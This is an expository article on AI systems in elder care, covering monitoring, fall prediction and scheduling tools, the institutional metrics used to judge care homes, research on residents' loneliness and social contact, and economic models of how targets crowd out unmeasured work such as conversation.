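# AI in elder care: institutional targets and residents' social lives

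## What do AI systems do in elder care, and what are they judged by?

Elder care, or long-term care, is the continuing help that people need when age, illness or dementia leaves them unable to manage daily life alone. It includes company as well as help with washing, dressing, meals, medicines and getting to the toilet. Relatives provide much of it unpaid. Paid staff provide the rest, either in care homes, where residents live with staff on duty day and night, or through home care, where workers visit clients at home. Care homes with registered nurses on site are usually called nursing homes. Between 2% and 5% of older people in developed countries live in a care home, according to *What is the prevalence of loneliness amongst older people* (Gardiner, Laud and colleagues, 2020). Care homes and home care providers now buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems that detect falls, predict illness,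 arrange shifts and visits, draft records and, in some homes, talk to residents.

Public money pays for a large part of this care. Japan and Germany run compulsory long-term care insurance, which pays providers according to each applicant's assessed level of need. In England, local councils pay for people with few assets, and everyone else pays for themselves. In the United States, most long-stay residents rely on Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. Inspection also varies by country. England's Care Quality Commission publishes a rating for each home, American inspectors cite homes for violating numbered federal standards, and Japanese prefectures and municipalities check that providers meet the rules on staffing and records. Inspectors talk to residents, but much of what they check is paperwork.

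Elder care is short of staff nearly everywhere. Japan's health ministry (厚生労働省, 2026) reports in *介護テクノロジーに係る施策の動向について* that the country had 2.15 million care workers in the 2022 financial year and will need 2.40 million in 2026 and 2.72 million in 2040. 溝川 (2026) surveyed organisations that run special nursing homes, which take people with heavy care needs, for Japan's Welfare and Medical Service Agency in *2025 年度 特別養護老人ホームの人材確保に関する調査について*. Of the homes that replied, 64.0% were short of staff, by an average of 5.5 people. The share had fallen by five percentage points in a year, but the average gap had grown by 1.9 people. These figures are a rough guide because only 845 of 3,342 organisations answered. The reasons for shortages are much the same across countries. In *The Invisible Human-in-the-Loop*, Sucharitrak (2026) lists low pay, heavy workloads, violence from the people in care and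 the lack of a career path among the causes of high turnover in American nursing assistants, who do up to 90% of the hands-on work.

### The kinds of system

People in elder care use "AI" for things that have little in common. Sucharitrak, a nursing assistant, says it may mean an alert threshold, a predictive model, a program that writes a note, or a robot, depending on who is speaking. Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) give a usable definition in *Artificial intelligence applications in long-term care facilities*. They count a technique as AI if it learns from data, searches adaptively for solutions, makes decisions with some independence, reasons under uncertainty or generates new content, and they exclude software that only follows a predefined procedure. The easiest of these tests for a buyer to apply is whether a product learns from data, and the main products differ on it.

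| System | What it takes in | What it puts out | Does it learn from data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices | Movement, weight on a bed or mat, breathing, images, sound | Alerts to staff; logs of sleep and movement | Radar and camera systems usually do; pressure mats and bed-exit alarms do not |
| Fall-risk prediction | Age, past falls, medicines, mental state, sometimes gait | A risk score for each resident | Yes, unless it only adds up points on a fixed scale |
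| Scheduling and staffing software | Staff availability and skills, care needs, visit times | A rota, or a route of visits | Demand forecasts often do; many rota builders follow fixed rules |
| Record-writing tools | Speech or short notes | A draft care record for the worker to correct | Yes |
| Physical robots | Load, position, a worker's commands | Help with lifting, walking or bathing | Rarely |
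| Companion robots | Touch, voice, sometimes faces | Movement, sounds, speech, games, video calls | Differs from model to model |

Commercial packages often mix several of these. Chang and Wang, in *Caregivers’ Phase-Specific Roles in Integrating Digital Technologies in Chinese Nursing Homes*, spent six months in two homes that were installing one such package. Infrared motion detectors, pressure mats, wearable trackers, bed-exit alarms and microphones all fed a single platform. Its algorithms, trained to distinguish routine activity from a fall or a long spell without movement, sent staff tiered alerts, from low-priority notices to emergency signals. The same data gave managers fall rates, mobility trends and risk scores. Most of this hardware is simple. The learning happens in the software that combines the signals, so a home that buys only the mat and the alarm has not bought AI, even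 if they are marketed as AI.

Nurses have traditionally assessed fall risk with a paper scale, adding up points for age, medicines and previous falls. Newer AI tools infer from past records how much weight to give such factors. A random forest, for instance, builds many decision trees, each from a different sample of the records, and pools their votes. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Enhancing Quality of Care* (Mileski, Mendoza Torres and colleagues, 2026), a rapid review of 28 studies, reports that such models sort residents by risk more accurately than the traditional scales. Whether fewer residents then fall is a separate question.

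Record-keeping is the clearest case of ordinary software being labelled AI. *AI智能设备重构养老机构照护体系*, a June 2026 article in the Chinese newspaper 经济参考报, describes a Beijing home where care workers had spent nearly 30% of their time filling in paper ledgers. The home gave them handheld terminals for ordinary data entry, and its operator says work efficiency rose by 40% and labour costs fell by 15%. Tools that use machine learning, such as the "ambient scribes" that turn speech into a structured note, are newer in care homes, and much of the evidence on them comes from hospitals and clinics.

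Companion robots are more prominent in the research than in daily care. *Artificial intelligence for older people receiving long-term care* (Loveys, Prina and colleagues, 2022), a systematic review, found 31 eligible articles, more than two-thirds of them about robots. The most common was PARO, a furry robot seal that moves and cries in response to touch and sound. Others included AIBO, a robot dog, and NAO, a small humanoid. Some robots, such as Guide and Cafero, also took vital signs and made video calls. Even specialists could not always tell from a paper whether a product contained AI, so Loveys and colleagues sometimes wrote to the paper's authors or searched the developer's website.

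In home care, the emphasis is more clinical. The studies in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing*, a scoping review from September 2026, deal mainly with assessment, remote monitoring and risk prediction, and coordinating nurses' work. One tool assesses wounds from photographs patients send in, and another screens for depression using remote cognitive tests.

Reliable adoption figures are scarce. Fukuoka prefecture in southern Japan surveyed all 8,193 of its care providers in late 2025 and reported the replies in *介護ロボット・ＩＣＴの導入状況に関するアンケート調査結果*. Of the providers that replied, 18.6% used care robots, another 8.9% partly used them, and 58.2% had none. The share rises to 73.8% if information technology of any kind is included. However, only 16.9% of providers replied, and those with something to report were probably more likely to do so. Japanese officials also count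 bed sensors and other monitoring devices as "care robots", so the term suggests more machinery than most of these buildings contain. Owning a device also doesn't mean using it, and *Acceptance of AI-based assistive technologies for autonomy support among older adults*, a review of 29 studies, found generally favourable attitudes but low actual use. Sucharitrak cites a Swedish survey in which only 52.1% of assistant nurses had received training in welfare technology, the Nordic term for such equipment.

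### What providers, payers and inspectors count

An institutional metric is a figure by which a provider, payer or inspector judges a service. Six recur across countries:

- **Staff hours**, as hours of care per resident per day or as a staffing ratio. Japan's basic rule for nursing homes is 3:1, three residents to one full-time care worker or nurse.
- **Falls**, usually per 1,000 resident-days, and sometimes only those that cause injury.
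- **Restraint use**, the share of residents whom staff confine with belts, bed rails or chairs they cannot leave.
- **Hospital transfers**, including emergency visits.
- **Completed records**, the share of required entries that staff have made on time.
- **Cost**, above all the cost of labour.

Several of these matter a great deal to residents. A broken hip can leave a person unable to walk, and few people want to be tied to a chair. All six come from records the provider already keeps, so they are easy to collect and compare.

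The benefits claimed for AI in elder care tend to be measured by institutional targets, such as costs and inspection results. One Chinese home in the newspaper's report replaced night patrols on foot with sensors and estimated that this saved about 100,000 yuan a year in management costs. Among the benefits of digital wound-care systems, Mileski and colleagues list an eleven-fold reduction in serious citations from inspectors for pressure injuries. Japan's health ministry takes a wider view in *介護現場の生産性向上等の推進* (2026), which describes productivity in care partly in terms of the burden on staff and partly in terms of the time they give to direct care. Direct-care time is closer to residents' lives than cost is, but it is still a proxy measure, used because what matters is hard to measure. Ten minutes of hurried toileting adds as much to the total as ten minutes of conversation.

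### How researchers measure residents' lives

The WHO-5 is a short well-being questionnaire from the World Health Organization. Respondents rate five statements about how often in the past two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken rested, and had days full of things that interest them. Ratings run from 0 ("at no time") to 5 ("all of the time"), for a total between 0 and 25. No statement mentions other people, so a resident who starts sleeping better can score higher without seeing anyone new. This limitation matters when the WHO-5 is used to test a sleep sensor.

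The Vitality Index is a Japanese scale that scores residents out of 10. Staff give 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five behaviours: waking, communicating, eating, using the toilet, and joining in rehabilitation or other activities. For communication, a resident who greets others unprompted gets 2, one who only responds gets 1, and one who does neither gets 0. The index measures a resident's drive to take part, not how much company the home offers.

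The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT), from the University of Kent, comes nearest to residents' own concerns. It covers eight areas of life, including social participation, control over daily life, occupation and dignity, and rates each on four levels, from an ideal state to high unmet need. Answers to the social question range from having as much contact as one wants with people one likes to feeling isolated. Researchers combine the eight answers into one score, using weights from surveys of public preferences. The highest score is 1.00, zero represents a state that survey respondents judged no better than being dead, and the lowest score is slightly below zero. For residents who cannot complete a questionnaire, a trained assessor combines observation with interviews of residents, staff and relatives, which takes time. A gain in safety or cleanliness can also offset a loss of company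 in the total score, and readers cannot see this unless researchers publish the areas separately.

Direct observation requires no effort from the resident. With the Maastricht Electronic Daily Live Observation tool (MEDLO), a researcher watches each resident for one minute in every twenty and notes the activity, the place, the resident's mood and any social interaction. Counts of this kind don't distinguish a kind word from a rebuke, so the Quality of Interaction Schedule (QUIS) sorts each exchange into one of five types. *Can Healthcare Assistant Training (CHAT) improve the relational care of older people?*, a hospital trial protocol, defines them as positive social (conversation and companionship), positive care, neutral, negative protective (keeping someone safe without explanation or reassurance) and negative restrictive (opposing someone's freedom of action without good reason). *QUALITY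 OF CARE INTERACTIONS IN ACUTE CARE* (McPherson, 2023) uses a version scored from 0 to 7, where higher scores are more positive. Observation is expensive, though, and people may behave better with a researcher in the room.

Many studies ask a nurse, a care worker or a relative to rate residents, because a resident with dementia may not remember the past week well enough to answer questions about it. *Outcome measures from international older adult care home intervention research* (Kelly, Cowan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 396 sets of trial data and found that care home staff reported 24.2% of the outcomes and residents reported 17.3%. The publications did not make clear who reported another 27.2%.

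These ratings agree poorly. *Comparing proxy rated quality of life of people living with dementia* (Robertson, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,056 pairs of ratings by staff and relatives of the same resident in 86 English care homes. The correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking. Staff gave slightly higher scores, and relatives were more likely to call a resident's quality of life poor. An earlier review by the same group, *Proxy rated quality of life of care home residents with dementia* (2017), found no average difference between staff and relatives across 1,290 ratings, so the gap in averages is small or unstable. The weak correlation is the greater problem, because two groups can have the same average and still disagree about nearly every resident.

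Residents tend to rate their quality of life higher than staff do. In *Inter-rater agreement of the Quality of Life-Alzheimer’s Disease (QoL-AD)*, 1,330 Europeans with dementia rated their own quality of life at 33.2 points on average, while their carers rated it at 29.8. Agreement was poor both in institutions and at home. *Exploring self-report and proxy-report quality-of-life measures for people living with dementia* describes the same pattern in care homes. This doesn't prove the staff wrong, since dementia can also affect a person's judgement of their own situation. In Japanese home care, Sakka, Igarashi and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Proxy-Rated and Self-Reported Quality of Life for Persons With Dementia*, found that nurses' ratings tracked clients' own answers more closely than relatives' ratings did.

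The 2017 review links staff ratings to the distress of the staff who made them. An AI device that makes the night shift easier might therefore raise a staff-rated score without changing anything for the resident. Staff also nearly always know whether the device is switched on, so their ratings are rarely blinded.

### Loneliness and conversation in care homes

Gardiner and colleagues pooled 13 studies with 5,115 care home residents and estimated that 61% were at least moderately lonely and 35% severely so. Individual studies put moderate or worse loneliness anywhere from 31% to 100%, and the team calculated that a new study could find almost any rate between 9% and 100%. Most of the studies excluded people with dementia, who make up a large part of the care home population. Other studies have found lower rates. Smith and Theeke (2025), in *Chronic Conditions and Loneliness Among Nursing Home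 Residents*, found that 37.7% of 131 American residents were lonely. *Prevalence of loneliness and social isolation among individuals with mild cognitive impairment*, a meta-analysis, estimated a rate of 42.7% for people with dementia in any setting.

Chawla, Kunonga and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Prevalence of loneliness amongst older people in high-income countries* that 28.5% of older people in general in these countries are lonely. This figure is an imperfect benchmark because studies use different questions and cut-offs to measure loneliness. Four studies in Gardiner's set offer a fairer comparison because they also asked similar people in the community, and all four found residents significantly lonelier. That does not show that moving into a home causes loneliness, since widowhood and illness often come before the move.

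For *Social interaction of people living with dementia in residential long-term care*, Gebhard, Lang and colleagues (2024) used the MEDLO tool to observe 106 residents with dementia in 12 German care homes, each from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. on two days. They recorded no social interaction in 71.9% of 6,134 observations, even though they counted any verbal or non-verbal communication, including when nobody responded. The figure ranged from 60.2% to 81.3% across the homes. When residents did have contact, it was with staff 43.4% of the time, with other residents 40.9% and with family or friends 3.9%. Interaction was about twice as common in communal spaces as in private rooms. Covid-19 rules limited access to care homes during the study, which ran from October 2020 to June 2022. However, earlier observation studies cited in the paper found no interaction in 62% to 83% of observations, so the pandemic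 probably explains only part of the result. The sample also excluded people cared for in bed, who may well have had less contact.

Residents without dementia have more company, though little of it comes from staff. For *Social interactions and quality of life of residents in aged care facilities*, Siette, Dodds and colleagues (2022) shadowed 39 such residents in six Sydney homes for eight daytime hours each, just before the pandemic. The residents spent 47.9% of the time alone and 20.2%, or roughly an hour and a half, communicating. They were with other residents for 34.7% of the time and with staff for 8.0%, in encounters averaging 84 seconds. Those who spent more time with other residents had a higher quality of life, and those who spent more time with staff had a lower one. Poor health is the most likely reason for the second result, because the questionnaire asked mainly about health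 and sicker people need more care. Even so, the result is a reason not to use time with staff as a measure of how good residents' social lives are.

Residents can lack social contact even when staff are in the room. *Capturing Interactive Occupation and Social Engagement* describes a dementia and mental health unit where staff were present in the sitting room for 85.83% of the observations, yet residents had neither social contact nor anything to do for 82.73% of their time there. *Quality in care homes* reports a similar pattern from wearable sensors in four care homes. Of 204,087 interactions recorded over two months, about 2% lasted longer than two minutes, and staff had more of these longer interactions with each other than with residents. The sensors detect who is near whom, so they cannot show whether anyone spoke.

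### Which outcomes the studies report

Research on care AI rarely measures residents' social lives outside robot trials. In the review by Loveys and colleagues, depression was an outcome 12 times, quality of life eight times, social interaction five times and loneliness four times. Every study that measured social interaction or loneliness tested a robot. The sensor trials recorded gait, balance, falls, hospital stays, cognition, depression and sleep. One of them also counted residents' interactions with caregivers, but it tested a system that coached people with dementia through washing their hands. The system was meant to help them manage with less help, and by that logic fewer interactions are better. The trials were small, with 71 participants on average, most had a high risk of bias, and only one took place in home care.

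Before that, many studies had evaluated only the algorithm. A 2021 review, *Application Scenarios for Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Care*, found 22 studies that reported whether the technology worked and 12 that reported a clinical or organisational outcome. One team built a system to detect residents trying to leave a dementia unit unnoticed and concluded that it might reduce such departures, but did not report whether it had.

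The newer literature is larger but has a similar focus. Mileski and colleagues sorted their 28 studies into seven themes and listed benefits for falls, wounds, diagnosis and staffing. Under "social, ethical, and demographic considerations" they wrote that they found none. They did list some social applications under mental health: voice companions that lowered depression and anxiety scores within four weeks, and socially assistive robots and virtual caregivers that stimulated engagement. The lack of benefits under the social theme reflects what researchers chose to study at least as much as what the systems do. In *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025), Jiaxin An found a similar gap in studies of conversational agents for older people's health. The paper divides autonomy into making decisions, pursuing one's own goals, controlling the device and fitting it responsibly into one's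 social surroundings. No study addressed the last of these, which includes how people balance talking to a machine with talking face to face, and how the machine fits into a shared home.

Care home research in general leans the same way. Of the 2,030 outcomes that Kelly and colleagues catalogued, 15.0% concerned physical and daily functioning and 8.3% medicines, compared with 1.0% for communication and vision together. They also note that few of the measures came from social care, though tools such as ASCOT have proved workable in care homes. Institutional metrics are not always properly tested either. *Can Technology Use Alleviate Workforce Needs in Finnish Assisted Living Services?*, from May 2026, notes that night-time monitoring can reduce the need for rounds, but research on its direct effects on the workforce is largely missing.

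*Digital Technologies That Support Meaningful Connections in Care Homes*, a 2026 review of 72 papers, lists suitable standard scales for measuring engagement, social closeness and loneliness. The review covered only technology that supports connection, so it cannot show how often those scales are used to evaluate bed sensors or rota programs. At least one monitoring trial has used a broader measure, ASCOT, as its primary outcome. *Impact of the Smarter Safer Homes Solution on Quality of Life* was a 12-month trial with older people living in their own homes, half of whom had sensors that tracked their daily activities.

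## How can a provider meet its targets while residents lose company and choice?

A care home can accurately report that it completed every record, answered every alarm and passed its inspection in a month when nobody sat down to talk with a resident. Staff have limited time, and managers and inspectors check only some of their work. Staff often make time for the tasks that are checked by spending less on those that aren't, such as talking with residents.

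### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. People usually shorten this to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) warns that later writers have used the idea so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous, and adds that the similar Campbell's law arguably came first. The psychologist Donald T. Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more its use distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

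Care records illustrate the difference between Goodhart's law and Campbell's. In a home where nobody counts completed records, they are probably a sign of attentive staff. Once inspectors count them, staff may fill in the gaps from memory at the end of a shift, which makes a complete record weaker evidence of good care. That is Goodhart's problem, and better data could solve it. Campbell's law also covers harm to the care itself. Staff may leave residents sooner in order to write, so care could get worse even if the records were perfectly truthful.

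Ratings of American nursing homes show how numbers can be corrupted. Since 2008 the federal government has rated the homes from one to five stars, partly on nursing hours. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of inaccurate self-reporting, found that homes at risk of losing a star tended to report higher staffing when the hours required for a given rating changed. *Barriers to Choosing High-Quality Healthcare Providers* (Cheng, 2025) found that Californian homes responded to the ratings by changing how much they invested in quality and which residents they admitted. But a provider can neglect residents' social lives without gaming its ratings.

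### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains how an honest worker comes to neglect something important. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect teaching curiosity, creative thinking and spoken expression to concentrate on what the tests covered. In earlier economic models, the worker usually had a single task, so a bonus could affect only how hard they worked. When a worker has several tasks, a bonus also shifts their attention from one to another.

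In a simple version of the model, a worker puts effort *m* into a task that the employer can measure and effort *u* into one that nobody can. Pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. The worker's cost of effort, C(*m* + *u*), depends only on the total. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people like working up to a point. With only a fixed wage, the worker therefore works up to that point and is happy to divide that effort as the employer prefers.

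A bonus for the measured task changes this. Both tasks are equally tiring, but only time spent on the measured one now earns extra money, so the worker puts all their effort into it, however small the bonus. If the unmeasured task is essential, the work is then worthless to the employer. The best contract in that case is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind taking risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a building contractor. The homeowner can easily check whether the work finished on time, but not the contractor's courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

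Real tasks seldom compete so completely. In the more general version, the best bonus is proportional to

Bₘ − Bᵤ × (Cₘᵤ / Cᵤᵤ)

Here Bₘ and Bᵤ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Cₘᵤ is how quickly one task becomes harder as the worker does more of the other, and Cᵤᵤ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, Cₘᵤ is positive and the bonus should be smaller, perhaps negative. If doing one makes the other easier, Cₘᵤ is negative and the bonus should be larger. In a care home, writing records usually competes with talking to residents, but washing need not, because a worker can chat while helping someone wash. Rewarding help with washing could therefore increase conversation, as long as the bonus doesn't also reward speed.

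An example with invented numbers shows the shift happening gradually. A care worker has an hour to divide between conversation and records, which take five minutes each. The worker enjoys talking to residents, but the value of each minute falls steadily, from 6 points for the first to zero for the sixtieth. A minute on records is always worth 2 points, because colleagues rely on the records. Any reward from the employer is added to those 2 points. The worker talks until another minute of conversation is worth no more than a minute on records.

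| Reward per minute on records | Minutes on records | Records completed | Minutes of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| 1 point | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| 2 points | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| 3 points | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 points | 60 | 12 | 0 |

The worker is equally busy throughout. A manager who sees only the number of completed records sees output triple.

Suppose a minute on records earns 2 points, and the home buys an AI tool that halves the time each record takes. The effect on conversation depends on how the home rewards records and sets shifts. If the home wants eight records and gives no credit for more, the worker finishes them in 20 minutes and has 40 minutes for conversation instead of 20. If the home rewards every record without limit, a minute on records now earns 4 points, and conversation drops to nothing. If the home keeps the eight-record limit but cuts 20 minutes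 from the shift, conversation stays at 20 minutes and the home saves on wages.

Care workers seldom earn a bonus for each record. The reward in the example represents anything that gives them more reason to do one task than another, such as a manager's praise, an easier inspection or protection from blame after a fall.

An experiment supports the basic prediction. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues introduced a piece-rate bonus for quantity in Chinese factories and collected more than 2,200 data points from 126 workers. The workers produced more, but quality fell. The effect could be weaker in care work, since many care workers are attached to the people they look after. It could also be stronger, because a missed conversation, unlike a faulty product, leaves nothing for a manager to examine afterwards.

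### Where the target enters an AI system

A target can enter an AI system through the model's training objective, the settings staff choose, or the contract or rule under which the home buys the system.

Developers score a fall-prediction model, for example, on the falls it predicts and the falls it misses. Unless they add other measures, a disturbed night or an unwelcome visit doesn't lower the score. The records used to train the model can also skew its predictions. If staff on one floor reported minor falls more carefully than staff on another, the model may overestimate the risk on that floor. Developers can change the objective or the data, but a home that has bought the finished product usually can't.

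The home usually controls the settings. Many models estimate the probability that a resident will fall, and someone must decide how high it has to be before staff receive an alert. Even if the probabilities are exactly right, alerts for residents at 2% risk will, on average, send a worker to 50 residents for every one who would have fallen. A home that has to explain its falls to inspectors, but not its residents' broken sleep, has good reason to accept the extra visits. Some fall sensors also let staff choose whether the alert comes when a resident stirs in bed, sits on the edge or stands up. The earliest alert gives staff the most time, but a restless sleeper can set it off all night. Staff responding to an alert may also tell a resident who only wanted to look out of the window to go back to bed.

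Staff also decide how often to make their rounds. With a bed sensor, they can leave sleeping residents undisturbed and spend the time with those who are awake, which is good for both privacy and company. But if they stop the rounds altogether, a resident who lies awake may see nobody until morning.

The contract or rule a provider works under determines how it uses the time that technology saves. The Chinese home that replaced night patrols with sensors measured the benefit in yuan. If a payer lets homes with sensors employ fewer people, the staff cuts use up the time saved and leave no more of it for residents. Home care providers that save travel time with scheduling software can likewise make visits longer or fit in more of them.

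An accurate model does not protect residents from a bad setting or a bad contract, and it may even make a bad contract more harmful. The better a sensor detects falls, the stronger the case for cancelling rounds that were officially meant to check for falls. Those rounds also brought a person to the door, but the specification never included that. A home that blames the algorithm for residents' loss of contact may replace it with a better one and leave them just as alone.

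### What happened when American homes had to publish their scores

The mechanism doesn't depend on AI, so research on nursing homes from before AI arrived can test it. In April 2002 the American federal agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid began publishing selected quality scores for nursing homes in six pilot states, and it extended the scheme nationwide that November. The scores included the shares of residents who spent most of their time in bed or a chair, who had lost control of their bowels or bladder, and who had become more depressed or anxious.

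In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that nursing homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut the resources they put into quality. This fits the multitask model, in which workers move effort from one task to another without necessarily doing less overall.

In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, a companion paper on the same policy, Lu compared 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Inspectors check about 190 standards covering quality of care, quality of life and administration. The published scores overlapped mainly with the quality-of-care standards. Publication began in only six pilot states, and inspectors reached different homes in different months, so Lu could compare the change after April in those states with the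 change elsewhere.

After publication began, homes in the pilot states received about 1.2 more citations per inspection than the comparison implied, against an average of 6.7. Citations for quality of life and administration, which averaged 4.5, accounted for 1.0 of the increase. Citations for the unpublished parts of quality of care did not change, perhaps because work on the published scores helped homes meet some of these standards but took time from others. Among the published scores, the share of residents with poor bowel or bladder control fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.6%. Scores for daily activities, moving about and depression did not change significantly.

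Nonprofit homes responded much as for-profit homes did, so a charitable mission was no safeguard. Among nonprofits, citations rose more at homes that relied more on donations, while homes without donations showed weak signs of improvement, even on unpublished standards. Publishing some scores therefore does not make everything else worse in every home.

The findings are also less informative about residents' social lives than the label "quality of life" suggests. Lu combined quality-of-life citations with those for administration, a category that includes rules on visitors, telephones, privacy and grievances but also on licences, paperwork and residents' money. An extra citation could therefore be for turning away a resident's visitor or for filing a form late.

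The size of the effect also depends heavily on statistical adjustment. In for-profit homes, the unadjusted figure for quality of life and administration rose from 4.64 to 4.88 citations per inspection in the pilot states and fell from 4.69 to 4.62 elsewhere. The difference between these changes is 0.31, less than a third of the adjusted estimate. The comparison covers only about five months after publication began. Lu also points out that moving effort to the published measures is not always harmful, since it may be a good use of scarce staff if those measures matter most for residents' health.

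*Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* studied people recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay. It covered 1999 to 2005 and compared homes that had to publish their scores with small homes that did not. Two of the three published measures improved. The rate of potentially preventable returns to hospital within 30 days, which was not published, did not improve significantly and in some cases worsened.

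This is weaker support for crowding out than Lu's result. If homes had improved their published scores and changed nothing else, the unpublished rate would also have stayed about the same. Crowding out requires a loss, and the losses here were inconsistent. Readmission is also a medical outcome, which a home could improve or worsen without changing how much company its residents have.

### A complaint from an English care home

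In *Keep algorithms out of care homes*, Woodgett (2025), who manages a small nonprofit home in Norfolk, describes how a scoring system marked the home down. Norfolk County Council, which pays for about half of the home's residents, inspects it with software called the Provider Assessment and Market Management Solution (PAMMS). An inspector visits and uploads records, and the software calculates the rating.

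The inspector spent two 12-hour days in the home, saw staff laughing with residents and heard praise from families. The written report described the staff as kind and thoughtful and the residents as very happy with them. The software still lowered the home's rating because, Woodgett writes, too few residents had filled in feedback forms. Woodgett also complains that the system favours large companies with compliance specialists.

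This is one manager's account of an unwelcome rating, and it includes neither the scoring rules nor a reply from the council. It gives the council's likely reasons for using the system. The national regulator may leave years between full inspections, and councils need to show that they are checking the care they pay for. Woodgett calls the software an algorithm, but nothing in the account suggests that it learns from data. The alleged fault is in the rule that turns evidence into a rating, and a more sophisticated program could apply the same rule.

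Feedback forms are meant to give residents a say, so counting them was not obviously bureaucratic. A low response could mean that staff never handed out the forms, that residents felt unable to criticise the home, or that many residents had dementia and could not complete a form. The number of forms is an indirect measure of whether the home listens to residents, and in this case the inspector had better evidence from talking to them.

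### The case for measuring

Institutional metrics can also reveal hidden neglect. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality*, a study protocol, summarises earlier research on American homes after public reporting began. It lists improvements in the use of physical restraints and antipsychotic drugs, in pain and in residents' ability to walk, and attributes them largely to the homes' efforts to improve care. Institutional metrics therefore gave some residents more control over their day.

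Ratings can also help people find better homes. *Do Report Cards Predict Future Quality?* used changes in how far patients lived from homes with different star ratings to separate the effect of the home from differences between patients. People who went to higher-rated homes were less likely to die, spent fewer days in the home and returned to hospital less often. Susan Feng Lu, who documented the decline in aspects of quality that were not published, also argued to a US Senate committee that disclosure is an effective way to make homes meet minimum standards (*Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu*, 2023).

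Homes' behavior between inspections is a further argument for measurement. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that American homes respond strongly to an inspection, but that nearly all of the response disappears as soon as the inspection ends. The ratings therefore probably overstate how good the homes normally are, though they still predict which ones are better. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) likewise found that homes slacken after an inspection, when another is unlikely.

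These results weaken the case for protecting conversation simply by measuring less. The fixed wage in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model works because people willingly put in a reasonable amount of effort without a bonus. If a home does less as soon as the inspector leaves, there is little reason to assume that its staff spend the time saved talking to residents.

AI could also leave staff more time for other tasks by making the measured ones quicker. Lu told the Senate committee that, in research with two colleagues, nurse staffing fell in high-end nursing homes and rose in low-end ones after they adopted automation. The homes that gained nurses had more people who could spend time with residents.

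### What evidence would settle it

The metrics should improve whether measured work crowds out conversation or frees up time for it, so better metrics can't show which has happened. A useful study would track staff hours and residents' social contact in homes before and after they install a system, and in similar homes that don't install one. If contact falls after a home cuts its staff, the cut is the most likely cause, but crowding out is more likely if staff hours stay the same while the measured work expands.

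A time study, in which staff log what they do minute by minute, could show whether saved time went into direct care or indirect work, such as record-keeping. To learn whether residents had better company, researchers would also need to observe them directly, using a scale such as QUIS, and ask them about company and control.

Researchers could check more specific predictions of the multitask model. Conversation should fall most in homes that attach the strongest rewards or penalties to the metric. Time spent sitting with a resident should fall more than talk during a wash, because it competes more directly with measured work. If conversation falls equally in all homes, something else is probably the cause.

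Researchers could also keep the model the same and change only the alarm threshold, the interval between rounds or the rule on what happens to saved hours. If residents then slept better or had more company, the improvement could not have come from a more accurate model.

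## Does fall detection make residents safer, and does it restrict them?

Fall-safety products do different things. A fall detector alerts staff after a resident has fallen, so it should be judged by how soon help arrives. A bed-exit alarm alerts staff when a resident is getting up. This should reduce falls, but only if someone is close enough to respond in time. A risk model estimates how likely each resident is to fall over the coming weeks or months, which helps only if staff act on the estimate.

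Research often doesn't separate these tasks clearly. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reviewed 33 studies from hospitals and care homes, 20 on detection systems and 13 on prediction models. The detection systems include both devices that recognise a fall and mattress sensors that warn when someone is getting up. The prediction models distinguished people who would fall from those who would not with moderate to strong accuracy. However, researchers had tested few of the models on data from another institution, and most were not linked to the care that people then received.

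### From signal to alert

The simplest device is a mat beside the bed. *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium* (Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues, 2026) describes one that measures 110 by 70 centimetres and closes an electrical contact when about 10 kilograms press on it. The mat does not detect anyone who gets out on the other side of the bed, and it responds only once the person's feet are on the floor.

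A piezoelectric sensor under the mattress gives an earlier warning. It turns pressure changes into an electrical signal, which software uses to work out whether the person is lying down, sitting up or moving about. On one geriatric ward, 32% of the bed-exit alarms from such a system were false, according to *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (Lahr, Schulze and colleagues, 2025).

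*Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection* (Kamo, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) tests a ceiling-mounted depth camera. The camera measures how far away things are by sending out near-infrared light and capturing the reflection, so it also works in the dark. Software inside the camera finds 18 points on the body, such as joints, and connects them into a stick figure. It tracks the figure at five frames a second and sends an alert when the change in posture meets its criteria for a fall. The manufacturer keeps these criteria secret, but a simple one might be that the hips drop quickly and stay near the floor. In early use, the software sometimes failed to detect the person in the infrared image or misplaced the points.

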